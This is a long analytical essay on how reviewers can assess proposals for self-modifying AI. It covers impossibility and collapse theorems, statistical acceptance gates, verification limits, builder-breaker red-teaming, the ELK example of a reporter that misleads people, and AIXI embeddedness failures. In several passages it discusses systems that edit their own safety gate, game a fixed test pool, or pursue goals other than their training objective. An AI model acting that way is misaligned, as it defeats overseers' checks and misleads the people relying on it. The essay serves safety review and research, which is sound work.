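Even a share that goes to zero doesn't always cause collapse. The introduction to the paper acknowledges that a vanishing share can still provide unlimited correction in total. With perfect learning, the part of the starting error that remains after $t$ rounds is

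$$(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_t).$$

If the outside shares are $1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on, this product is $1/(t+1)$, so only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds. If they are $1/4, 1/9, 1/16$ and so on, at least half of the error always remains. The outside share goes to zero in both cases, but only the first model approaches the real data. Real training also adds new errors in every round, and these would have to shrink too, perhaps because each round uses more data. A reviewer needs to know how fast the share falls and how large the new errors are.

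The theorems also apply only when the aim of training is to match a distribution. Zenil and colleagues distinguish systems trained this way from those with an outside standard of success. For example, the program AlphaZero learned by playing games against itself, but fixed rules determined who won.

In one remark, the paper claims that the impossibility results hold wherever the truth is not "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". The theorems don't support this broader claim. A robot that measures the results of its experiments has a source of correction that is neither formal nor executable, and the paper elsewhere describes a similar scientific agent as "strongly grounded".

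### A condition that disappeared from the headlines

Public accounts of this work have left out its condition on outside data, and so extended a theorem about one kind of training loop to every kind of self-improvement. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* examines a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, titled "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!", which claimed that recursive self-improvement in language models is "mathematically impossible". Zenil and colleagues write that their results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse".

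The paper encourages readers to overestimate what its theorems prove. Its subtitle begins "The Singularity Is Not Near", and it places current language models on "the collapse trajectory we have proven". The claim about current models follows only if the outside signal in their training is vanishing, which the theorems assume but do not prove.

Web Directions makes the opposite mistake when it calls the result a theorem about "a system nobody is building". Whether anyone is building such a system is an empirical question, and a reviewer of unbuilt designs may well be asked to assess one. The collapse result is directly relevant if a proposed system is meant to gradually replace all outside data and tests with its own output and judgments.

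### Using an impossibility theorem against a proposal

Someone might propose a coding assistant that retrains itself every month on the programs it has written that pass its users' tests. A gate gives each new version ten minutes on each of 500 tasks and adopts it if it solves more of them than the current version. The proposer promises that the gate will adopt every version that is really better and no others. A critic replies that Moser and colleagues have proved such a gate impossible, and that Zenil and colleagues have proved that the assistant will collapse.

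Before accepting either objection, a reviewer should check what the theorem is about, because a familiar word may have an unusual definition. Web Directions gives the example of a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, which proved that hallucination is inevitable in language models. The paper counted any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function as a hallucination, so every finite system hallucinates by that definition. Of the theorems behind the two objections, Moser and colleagues' is about gates that judge arbitrary programs, and Zenil and colleagues' is about models that learn to imitate a mixture of real data and their own output.

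Next, the reviewer should check the proposal against every hypothesis of the theorem. The assistant's gate always stops, as the theorem requires, since 500 tasks take at most about 83 hours. But if retraining changes only the numerical parameters of a fixed model, the candidates are not arbitrary programs. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so there are finitely many possible versions. A correct gate then exists in principle, as a table with the right verdict for every pair of versions, although nobody knows how to write that table. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the author's promise, but the promise is still unsupported, because nothing in the proposal shows that this particular gate would give the right verdicts. If the author also let the assistant rewrite its surrounding code without restriction, the theorem would apply and the promise would be false.

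The collapse theorem doesn't apply to the proposal as written, because the users' tests provide an outside signal. It could apply if the assistant began writing its own tests and judging for itself whether the answers were right.

Finally, the reviewer should ask which restriction would take the design outside the theorem, and what it would cost:

| Hypothesis | Restriction that removes it | Cost |
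|---|---|---|
| The gate must judge behaviour with no time limit. | The author makes promises only about a score with a time limit. | That score can rise while the true score falls. |
| The gate must never miss an improvement. | The gate accepts a change only with a proof. | The system loses improvements that it can't prove. |
| Any program can be a candidate. | Updates may change only the parameters of a fixed model. | The system can't redesign itself. |
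| The gate is fully automatic. | A person makes the final decision. | Updates are slower, and people make mistakes too. |
| The share of outside data goes to zero. | Every round includes a fixed share of outside data. | The system always depends on an outside source. |

Web Directions recommends similar questions, and adds that a reader needn't ask whether the proof is correct, because it "almost certainly is". This is too trusting for a reviewer, because Schmidhuber's optimality theorem needed a stronger assumption than the one he stated. Moser and colleagues provide a version of their three main theorems that a computer can check, which makes a mistake in those proofs much less likely. A reviewer would still need to check whether a particular proposal meets the theorems' hypotheses.

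The specification also has to include any restriction the author relies on. For example, if the coding assistant depends on tests from its users, the author should say what happens when the users stop writing tests.

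## Can a statistical guarantee stand in for a proof?

Tests cannot prove that a change is an improvement, but a gate that relies on them can keep the probability of ever accepting a bad change below a chosen limit. This guarantee requires no axioms about the hardware or the surroundings. In the block-copy example, a gate that timed the new routine on the actual chip would have rejected the harmful rewrite. However, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the test data, and each successive change requires more evidence than the last.

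The main example is the Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and have since revised heavily.

### Testing one change

The gate runs the current version and the candidate under the same conditions, for example on the same task, and records the difference in score. Suppose it collects $n$ independent differences, each between $a$ and $b$, with average $\hat{\mu}$. It accepts the candidate only if

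$$\hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} > 0.$$

The left side is a lower confidence bound on the true average improvement. By Hoeffding's inequality (1963), the true average lies below this bound with probability at most $\delta$. A candidate no better than the current version therefore passes with probability at most $\delta$.

The 100-task agent described earlier accepted any candidate that beat the recorded score. The difference on each task is −1, 0 or 1, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the formula subtracts about 24 percentage points. A candidate would have to lead by more than that to pass.

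Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it assumes only that the differences have known limits. An exact test can be less conservative when each task is either solved or not. The test ignores tasks on which both versions get the same result and treats the others as coin flips. If the candidate wins 12 of 13 of these tasks, the chance of a result at least this good from a fair coin is 14/8,192, or about 0.0017.

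### Dividing up an error budget

A 5% error rate for each change adds up. A gate that tests 50 worthless candidates independently at this rate accepts at least one of them with a probability of about 92%. The designer therefore sets a total error rate and gives each attempt a share of it. With a total of 0.05, one possible schedule gives the $n$-th attempt

$$\delta_n = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

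Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots = \pi^2/6$, the shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many attempts the system makes. The first attempt gets about 0.030, the tenth gets about 0.0003, and the first ten use 94% of the 0.05.

The table shows roughly how many tasks the Hoeffding test needs at each stage, for two sizes of measured gain:

| Attempt | Share of the error budget | Tasks for a 5-point gain | Tasks for a 2.5-point gain |
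|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.030 | 2,800 | 11,200 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 6,500 | 25,900 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 10,200 | 40,700 |

The tenth attempt has a hundredth of the first attempt's share but needs only 2.3 times as many tasks, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of the share. Shrinking gains increase the requirement more, since halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks. The result of 12 wins in 13 would pass on any of the first four attempts and fail from the fifth onward.

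Rejected candidates use up the budget too. The gate can conserve it by screening candidates with a quick preliminary test and using a share only when it runs a formal confirmation on fresh data. In 2025 Wu and colleagues claimed that counting confirmations instead of rounds made the gate better at detecting real gains. They had artificially added 4 points to each candidate's measured accuracy at confirmation, and only the gate that counted confirmations accepted a change. But the two gates ran their confirmations in different rounds, so the comparison was not like for like. In the current version of the paper, they claim no general advantage for the method.

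### What the guarantee covers

The probability that the system ever accepts a change that is not a real improvement is at most 5% if two conditions hold. Before each confirmation, the system must fix the candidate, the current version and the attempt's share of the 5% error budget. The test's error rate must also stay within that share, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The proof adds up the shares, which doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier results. If the score also keeps the same meaning throughout, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted version is better than the one before.

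This guarantee is vacuous, like Schmidhuber's. It also covers only the average score, and a change can raise the average while ruining performance on a rare but important task.

The proofs need checking here too. Wu and colleagues also use a test that the gate can apply as results arrive. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on the candidate at each comparison. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units.

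The 2025 version carried the money over from one candidate to the next and claimed the same guarantee for the whole sequence. Suppose a good first change leaves the gate with 24 units, and a harmful second candidate then does badly and reduces this to 21. Because 21 is still above 20, the gate accepts the second candidate even though the evidence was against it. The proof works only if no earlier candidate was a real improvement. In the current version, the money starts again at 1 for each test.

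### Safe gates that accept very little

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, setting the true effect of every candidate so that they knew which decisions were errors. Every observation was +1 or −1, and the largest real gain in the average was 0.10. The gate with a shared error budget made an error in 0.15% of runs, compared with 3.95% for a gate that allowed a 5% chance of error on each test separately. But the shared-budget gate accepted an average of only 0.32 of about 17.7 real improvements per run, or less than 2%. When the largest gain was 0.25, it accepted about 28%.

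Some of this loss comes from the screening step and the choice of test, but a better test could recover only part of it. For a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, the test has a 4.6% probability of accepting on the tenth confirmation. By the paper's calculation, no test with the same error share and observation limit could exceed 14.6%. A system that makes many small improvements needs more data for each one.

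A second simulation used integrals with known answers. At one accuracy setting, a gate with only a screening step accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while the gates that added a confirmation step made no observed errors.

The evidence from real machine learning is weaker. The 2025 version reported certified gains in image classification and in a simulated lunar landing. The current version no longer describes the gains on CIFAR-10, a standard image set, as certified, because the lower bounds were negative. It also acknowledges that the bounds plotted for the lunar landing don't demonstrate certification.

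A result on the harder image set CIFAR-100 also looks doubtful. Over 30 pairs of training runs, accuracy rose by 5.51 points, with a reported lower bound of +0.31. Differences in accuracy can range from −100 to +100 points, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the Hoeffding formula subtracts about 39 points from the observed gain. The reported bound would require a range only about 27 points wide, and a designer would have to justify that narrower range before seeing the results.

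On ImageNet-100, another image set, one candidate led by 2.9 points in a screening with 4 pairs of runs. It trailed by 4 points in a confirmation with 12 pairs and longer training. The gate rejected it, as designed, although the longer training may also have changed which version was better. The paper is a preprint and does not claim evidence from a long run of real self-modification.

### Limiting everything the system could become

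A designer can try to bound the error of every version the system could reach, rather than test each change separately. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), now titled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, takes this approach. The theorem described earlier, about the capacity of all reachable predictors taken together, comes from this paper and assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

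If the capacity is at most $K$, then with $m$ examples the measured error of every reachable predictor is close to its true error. The largest gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

apart from a constant factor. The bound covers all predictors at once, so the way the system chose among them doesn't matter.

If the capacity is unbounded, then for any $m$ there are $2m$ examples that the reachable predictors can label in every possible way. A system that has seen the labels of only half of these examples has no information about the other labels. For some labelling, it will therefore get at least half of the unseen examples wrong on average.

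This second half of the theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that holds for all possible data, but the system may still do well on the data it encounters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern deep learning often performs far better than such bounds predict. They also prove that some systems would expand their capacity forever, assuming that the system's utility rewards capacity itself and that a suitable change is always available. A critic can't use this result against a design without showing that the design meets both assumptions.

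The paper originally stated the condition incorrectly, limiting the capacity of each reachable version of the system separately. Suppose each version contains a single fixed rule for labelling examples. Each version's capacity is zero because it can't label even one example in two ways, but if the system can switch to any other rule, the versions together can fit any data. The paper now limits the capacity of all reachable versions taken together.

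Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into an acceptance rule called Two-Gate. The first gate requires the error on separate validation data to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely measurement error and $\tau$ is a chosen margin. The old and new measurements may each be off by $\varepsilon$, so the $2\varepsilon$ covers both and the true error falls by at least $\tau$. The second gate requires the new version to stay within a set of predictors that the designer fixed in advance, with capacity at most $K$.

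The designer can then test any number of changes on the same validation data without shrinking the error budget, provided that they chose the collection and the thresholds before seeing the data. However, the first gate is hard to pass. If the constant factor is 1, a capacity of 1,000 and 100,000 validation examples give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.10, so a change must reduce the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. Lowering that requirement to 2 points takes about 10 million examples. The known capacity bounds for neural networks grow with the number of parameters, so the rule would probably accept almost no changes to a model with billions of parameters.

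The margin also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30% and can fall no lower than 10%, a margin $\tau$ of 1 point allows at most 20 changes.

The guarantee holds only while the Two-Gate rule stays in force. A system that could edit the rule might have an incentive to weaken it, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. The first version of their paper included small numerical experiments in which the rule led to lower test error than policies without it, but the current version contains only theory. According to its header, it was reviewed on OpenReview, a site that hosts peer reviews, which alone doesn't establish where it was accepted.

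### Can changes continue forever at a finite risk?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can meet two conditions. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that it accepts the $n$-th change if that change is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The conditions are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

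The first keeps the total risk finite, and the second rules out a gate that eventually stops accepting changes. "Useful" here means only that the gate accepts safe changes, whether or not they improve anything.

Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict if $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any observation a safe change could produce might also come from an unsafe one. It also limits how much more typical of safe changes an observation can be. (Formally, a measure called the Rényi divergence must be finite at a high enough order.) By a standard inequality,

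$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \leq C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

with fixed constants $C$ and $\beta < 1$. The assumptions allow a choice of $\beta$ with $p\beta > 1$, so the right-hand side has a finite sum, and so does $\mathrm{TPR}_n$.

The schedule used above has $p = 2$, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose the gate receives one number for each change, and this number follows a bell curve whose mean is one standard deviation higher for safe changes than for unsafe ones. The best possible acceptance rates then add up to about 0.55, so even if every proposal were safe, we would expect the gate to accept about half a change in total, however long it ran.

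Scrivens points out that the two conditions don't always conflict, since the best gate can meet both if the risk falls more slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. Progress is still very slow. In the bell-curve example, a gate whose error rates add up to 1 over a million attempts can accept at most about 87 safe changes on average.

A better solution is to collect more evidence for later changes. Scrivens assumes a fixed pair of distributions or, in an extension, distributions whose difference stays within a fixed limit. Averaging independent measurements separates safe from unsafe changes more clearly, and with enough measurements the difference exceeds any such limit. In the bell-curve example, a gate can accept half of all safe changes if it takes 4 measurements on the first attempt, 12 on the tenth, 30 on the thousandth and 57 on the millionth. Its error rates add up to at most 0.05,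 and it never stops accepting changes. This works only if safe and unsafe changes differ by some minimum amount, since telling them apart takes ever more data as the difference approaches zero.

Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for gates that collect at most $N$ observations of +1 or −1 per attempt. Any sequence of observations is at most $2^N$ times as likely for a real improvement as for a worthless change. The gate therefore accepts the $n$-th candidate with probability at most $2^N\delta_n$, and the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most $2^N\delta$. With $N = 512$, this bound is far too large to predict when acceptances would stop, but it does show that they eventually stop if the evidence limit is fixed and the error budget is finite.

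Scrivens favours replacing statistical classifiers with verifiers that prove a change safe. In his construction, the system starts from a version with a known safety margin $m$. If a change of size 1 in the parameters can alter the behaviour by at most $L$, then every version within distance $m/L$ of the start is safe. The verifier accepts only those versions.

The verifier is a yes-or-no rule based on the parameters, and it accepts only versions within a fixed distance of the system's starting point. No unsafe version lies within that distance, so the overlap assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore limits gates that have too little information, whether or not they are called verifiers. The fixed distance also limits how much the system can improve.

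Scrivens tested the construction on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted a version as safe if its prediction quality stayed within a set limit. All 50 random changes within the permitted distance were safe. But 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and random changes can miss the most harmful direction. Scrivens also estimated $L$ from samples, with a fivefold safety factor, so the experiment didn't prove that the accepted versions were safe. Scrivens derives a formula for a bound on $L$, but for a model the size of Qwen-7B, using that bound would allow only about two training steps. The paper is a single-author preprint.

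### Assumptions to check

Each of these results depends on bridging assumptions about the system as built:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Each attempt uses fresh evidence. | The proposer has already seen the test tasks. |
| The observations are independent. | 2,800 results come from 28 tasks, each repeated 100 times. |
| The budget counts every attempt. | An engineer restarts a failed test, or resets the budget with each new release. |
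| The task distribution is stable. | Users bring harder tasks once the system improves. |
| The score has known limits. | One failure costs far more than the designer's assumed worst case. |
| Every change must be a strict improvement. | The gate tolerates losses of up to 1 point, and 30 accepted changes lose up to 30 points. |
| The gate stays in force. | The system can edit the threshold or the count of attempts. |
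| The capacity limit covers all reachable versions together. | The designer limits code, tools and memory separately but not in combination. |

Wu and colleagues show that a gate can get fresh evidence from a fixed pool of tasks if it draws a new random sample after each candidate is finalized. The guarantee then covers only the average score on that pool, which a system could improve by learning the pool's answers without getting better at anything else.

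A reviewer should also ask what happens to the guarantee when an assumption fails. The 2025 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine claimed that its certificates would "remain valid but conservative" if the data were correlated or drifted over time. This is wrong in general. If 28 tasks are each repeated 100 times with identical results, the gate has 28 independent observations, but the formula treats them as 2,800 and subtracts only a tenth of what it should. The gate can then accept harmful changes much more often than its stated error rate allows. Drift can be as damaging, because a candidate that is better on the test tasks may be worse on the tasks users bring later.

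## What methods do reviewers use when there is nothing to run?

In the checks described so far, reviewers ask whether the proposed machine would meet the hypotheses of a theorem. Many proposals contain no theorem, and those that do usually make claims that the theorem doesn't cover. For these cases, reviewers use other methods from AI research, mathematics and engineering. These methods take anywhere from an afternoon of working through the text on paper to several weeks of work by a team.

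### Taking the names away

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A researcher who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes this advice. He also thought the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon helped write, should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

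A reviewer can apply this advice to a whole proposal by replacing the name of every component, and verbs such as "understands" and "evaluates", with neutral labels. Under each label, the reviewer writes only the inputs, outputs and required properties that the specification gives. The reviewer then rereads the argument and marks the steps that no longer follow.

Yudkowsky's seed AI, for example, is an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. If "understand" is renamed G0034, the seed AI becomes a program that performs G0034 on its source code and then rewrites it, which doesn't imply that the rewrite will be any good. The Gödel machine loses much less from renaming. If the proof searcher becomes C2 and the utility function becomes F1, the argument for Theorem 4.1 is unchanged, because it never relied on the names. But "globally optimal" becomes "better by F1 than waiting for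 C2", which sounds much less impressive.

Reviewers should also replace the names of tests with neutral labels. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, researchers name benchmarks after skills such as reading comprehension, although the benchmarks don't measure the general ability. So "the successor must pass the safety benchmark" should become "the successor must score at least 90 on list T7", and the reviewer should ask to see the list.

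Renaming can reveal a missing premise, but it can't show that the premise is false. A loop called "UNDERSTAND" might work very well. Renaming also won't expose a precise but wrong statement, such as the axiom that gave the wrong time for a block copy.

McDermott also complained about programs described in full when "only a preliminary version" existed, a complaint that applies to unbuilt designs. Ireson-Paine's later summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, highlights McDermott's description of a researcher who finds the faults of version I and then behaves as if he had written version II. This discourages other people from working on the problem, because it looks solved. To counter this, reviewers can mark each behaviour described in a paper as "ran", "partly ran" or "never ran". This is especially useful when a proposal cites an earlier prototype, since the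 prototype may have lacked the part that the new argument relies on. McDermott admitted to these faults himself and expected people in other fields to be just as bad.

### Is one part as hard as the whole?

In *Godel Machines*, a short commentary on Schmidhuber's design, Michael Zhang wrote that assuming the proof searcher exists "almost feels like cheating". He reasoned that if a Gödel machine would give us general AI, creating one must be as hard as creating general AI. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. If solving problem B would also solve problem A, then B is at least as hard as A.

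This criticism applies to every design that would produce general AI, including any that eventually works, so it is not a good reason to reject the machine as a whole. Reviewers learn more by asking how the difficulty is spread over the parts, and Zhang goes on to say that nearly all of it lies in the searcher.

A reviewer can test which component would supply most of a design's promised ability by imagining that component alone, and then the design without it. Suppose the component is a searcher that quickly finds proofs about which of two options has the higher utility. One could use it to choose actions directly, so it would already be close to a general AI. Without the searcher, the design is an ordinary learning program, a clock and some bookkeeping. Most of the promised ability must therefore come from the searcher and its axioms.

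Zhang's criticism still needs a qualification. The searcher in Schmidhuber's specification isn't especially hard to write, since it just tries proof techniques in a fixed order and gives the shorter ones more time. It is harder to write one that finds something useful before the machine wears out. The searcher is therefore not an impossible component, but its speed depends on luck or on the designer's choice of axioms and instructions.

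A reviewer can object that a proposal assumes a component as hard to build as the whole system. This objection is decisive only if the reviewer can prove it, and otherwise it is an informed opinion. The impossibility theorem of Moser and colleagues makes a proof possible in some cases, because a component that judged arbitrary programs perfectly would decide questions that no program can decide. A proposal that assumes a very difficult component can still be worth reading if the main claim is about something else. For example, the GOLEM design assumes a general AI, but Goertzel's main claim is that the system will keep its goals.

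Zhang suggested approximating the searcher if it is too hard to create. The Statistical and Darwin Gödel Machines do roughly this by replacing proofs with tests. Approximation changes the guarantee, so the reviewer has to assess the approximate version from scratch.

### Break it, repair it, break it again

Paul Christiano described another approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a training algorithm that seems like it might produce a safe AI, then tries to tell a concrete, plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately works against people. If he finds such a story, he changes the algorithm to block it and tries to tell another. He can do many rounds of this in the time one experiment would take, including for AI systems that don't exist yet.

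Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used this approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report that the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021. They present the work as a game between a "builder", who proposes training methods, and a "breaker", who looks for a case in which each method fails. The breaker's case doesn't have to be likely, as long as nobody can rule it out.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted pictures look good. But a thief could put a fake picture in front of a camera. The predictor might "know" that the diamond is gone, in the sense that its internal calculations depend on the fact, while the predicted picture looks perfect. The builder wants to train a further component, called the reporter, to answer questions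 from what the predictor knows. Simplified, three of the exchanges go like this:

| Builder | Breaker |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer. | The reporter learns to say what a person watching the cameras would say. It gets every training case right and is wrong when the cameras mislead people. |
| Penalise complicated reporters, because a model of a person is complicated. | The predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them honestly is even more complicated. |
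| Penalise slow reporters, because simulating a person takes a lot of computing. | Honest translation takes even more. |

In early 2022 the Center invited outsiders to take the builder's role. It received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for every environment it considers possible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs priors that meet the formal requirements but make AIXI misbehave badly. One of them makes the agent believe that departing from a fixed policy (such as doing nothing) leads to misery forever. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never learns that the belief is false. The paper suggests adding a component that makes the agent explore.

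This method produces a specific failure that the author has to answer, which is much more useful than a general worry. Reviewers should also keep a list of the repairs it prompts, because each one adds a premise. The exploration component, for example, is dangerous in a world where some experiments are fatal, so the repaired agent needs an assumption about how far it can recover from mistakes. A repair can also undo an earlier one, so the reviewer has to check the final version against all the old stories again.

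The main weakness is that failing to find a story of how the design fails proves very little, since the breaker may just have run out of ideas. A standard based on the worst imaginable case can also reject a design that would work well in nearly all real ones. That seems acceptable for a system that could do irreversible harm, but rather strict for a coding assistant with good backups.

### Putting the machine inside its world

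Many specifications treat the machine and its surroundings as separate things that exchange messages. But a real machine's parts give off heat and break, and people can tamper with them. A reviewer therefore lists every channel the specification allows between the machine and the world, then every further channel that real hardware would have. The reviewer then invents a situation in which one of the missing channels matters and asks whether the machine could represent the problem.

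Researchers have done this most thoroughly with AIXI. It predicts what it will perceive with a weighted mixture of possible environments,

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $a_{1:t}$ are its actions up to step $t$, $e_{1:t}$ are the resulting observations and rewards, and $w_i$ is the weight of environment $\nu_i$. The actions appear only on the right of the double bar, as something that arrives from outside. No environment in the mixture can change how the agent chooses them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to somebody playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating him.

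In one game that critics have invented, a robot running AIXI(t,l), the computable version of AIXI, holds goods worth \$1 and can swap them for goods worth \$100. Its trading partner first inspects the robot's memory and agrees only if the first eight registers contain a simple program that commits the robot to the swap. A short hand-written program can win this game, but AIXI(t,l) never does, however long it trains, because it controls only its outputs and not the memory that holds its code.

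Defenders replied that the fault lay in the wiring between the agent and the robot. The agent could write the commitment if the designer connected its output to its program memory. But then the machine might stop being AIXI(t,l) after one step, and the theorems about AIXI(t,l) would no longer apply to it. Defenders also pointed out, correctly, that people can't rewrite their own brains on request, but reviewers of self-modifying designs are assessing machines that are supposed to have that ability.

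In a second game, devised by Nate Soares, an agent can take one of ten prizes from a box, or crack the box with a very long calculation and take them all. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent heats up. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, doubts that this is a good example. If the agent controls which calculations its hardware performs, it can learn that some of them lead to bad results, and if it doesn't, the game is unfair. He proposes a version in which overheating makes the agent take actions that it didn't choose. He also proposes a simpler one, from Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

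The exchange shows how to improve a thought experiment. Wyeth's replacement is stronger because the failure no longer depends on how the agent is attached to its hardware. He and Hutter also worked out a repair, in which the agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step and treats any difference as something the world did to it.

A critic can always design such a game to make a particular agent fail, though. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that when the environment contains the agent's code, for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The reviewer should therefore check that a sensible agent with the same information could do well in the game. The game with the robot at the nuclear site passes this check, because a person would soon learn to stay out of the radioactive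 rooms.

Orseau and Ring write that neither the Gödel machine nor AIXI can predict, even in principle, that somebody will change its code from outside, for example to install a more efficient version. The Gödel machine could accept outside proposals through a special protocol that required a proof, but they consider this a restricted case. "Even in principle" may be too strong, because Schmidhuber allowed for hardware that makes errors with some probability, and a designer could perhaps describe an outside edit as such an error. The axioms would have to mention it, and a reviewer can check whether they do.

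Their alternative removes the boundary altogether. The environment runs the agent, and the agent is simply some of the environment's bits. If $\pi_t$ stands for those bits at step $t$, the value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces those bits, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. There are no actions or observations left in the formula. The programmers choose the first string of bits, up to a maximum length, and the environment does the rest. In one illustration, the agent is a patch of cells on a grid and has a "heart", a pattern that it must keep intact while other moving patterns threaten to destroy it. Wyeth and Hutter think that this model captures all the problems of being part of the world, but that it assumes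 too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### From a story to a theorem

A good story about how a system would fail can be mistaken for proof that it would. For example, AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself isn't in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among those the first one considers. This gap doesn't prove that the first AIXI would behave badly, because a wrong model can still make good predictions.

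The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and everything else as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter note that people usually assumed this fails but hadn't proved it. They studied the simplest environment they could, which returns each action, a 0 or a 1, to the agent as its reward and shows it nothing else. They showed that, although this pattern is easy to see, for some sequences of actions the agent never settles on the right prediction, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero.

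However, the proof of failure requires an adversary to choose those actions, and the agent might never choose them itself. It is still unknown whether the agent would do well in reasonable environments. The agent's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that if one rescales them to add up to exactly 1, the agent learns every deterministic environment in its class, even when an adversary picks the actions. They don't expect this to extend to environments with randomness, but that question is open too.

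A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The agent can then include itself among the things it considers. But it still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that never needs to think faster has little reason to want a faster successor. The analysis therefore leaves out one of the main things a reviewer of a self-modifying design would like to know.

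### Comparing rivals on the same questions

When several proposals compete for the same purpose, a reviewer can ask all of them the same questions. Evan Hubinger did this in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), using four criteria:

- Outer alignment: if the system did perfectly on its training objective, would that be what people want?
- Inner alignment: would training actually produce a system that pursues this objective, or one that pursues something else and happens to do well in training?
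- Training competitiveness: could a developer train the system at a cost similar to that of less careful rivals?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system be as useful as those rivals?

Hubinger gives arguments under each heading without reducing them to numbers. The headings help because they can bring out weaknesses that an author presenting only the safety argument might not mention. In one proposal he reviews, "microscope AI", developers train a model only to predict data and then study its internal workings, so that people can learn what it has learned and act on the knowledge themselves. This avoids some of the dangers of an AI that acts in the world, but the proposal is weak on performance wherever somebody wants a system that works on its own, because people would have to do all the acting.

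Comparing the entries also shows what the proposals have in common. Most of Hubinger's eleven need much better tools for inspecting a model's internal workings than existed in 2020. Because these proposals depend on the same missing component, they could all fail together, so having many of them offers less protection than it seems to.

Useful criteria for self-modifying designs might include whether the system can edit its gate, what outside evidence the gate receives, and what happens if the gate is wrong. Adding up the scores would be a mistake. A design that gets 5 out of 5 on three criteria and 0 on the fourth has a higher total than one that gets 3 on all four, 15 against 12. But if the zero means that the system can switch off its own gate, the other scores hardly matter. Fixed criteria also leave out whatever their author didn't think of, and reviewers can't use them to judge whether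 any of the designs is good enough.

### Letting a computer check the proof

If a proposal depends on a theorem, someone can write the definitions, hypotheses and proof in a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, which checks that every step follows. Moser and colleagues did this in Lean for their main results.

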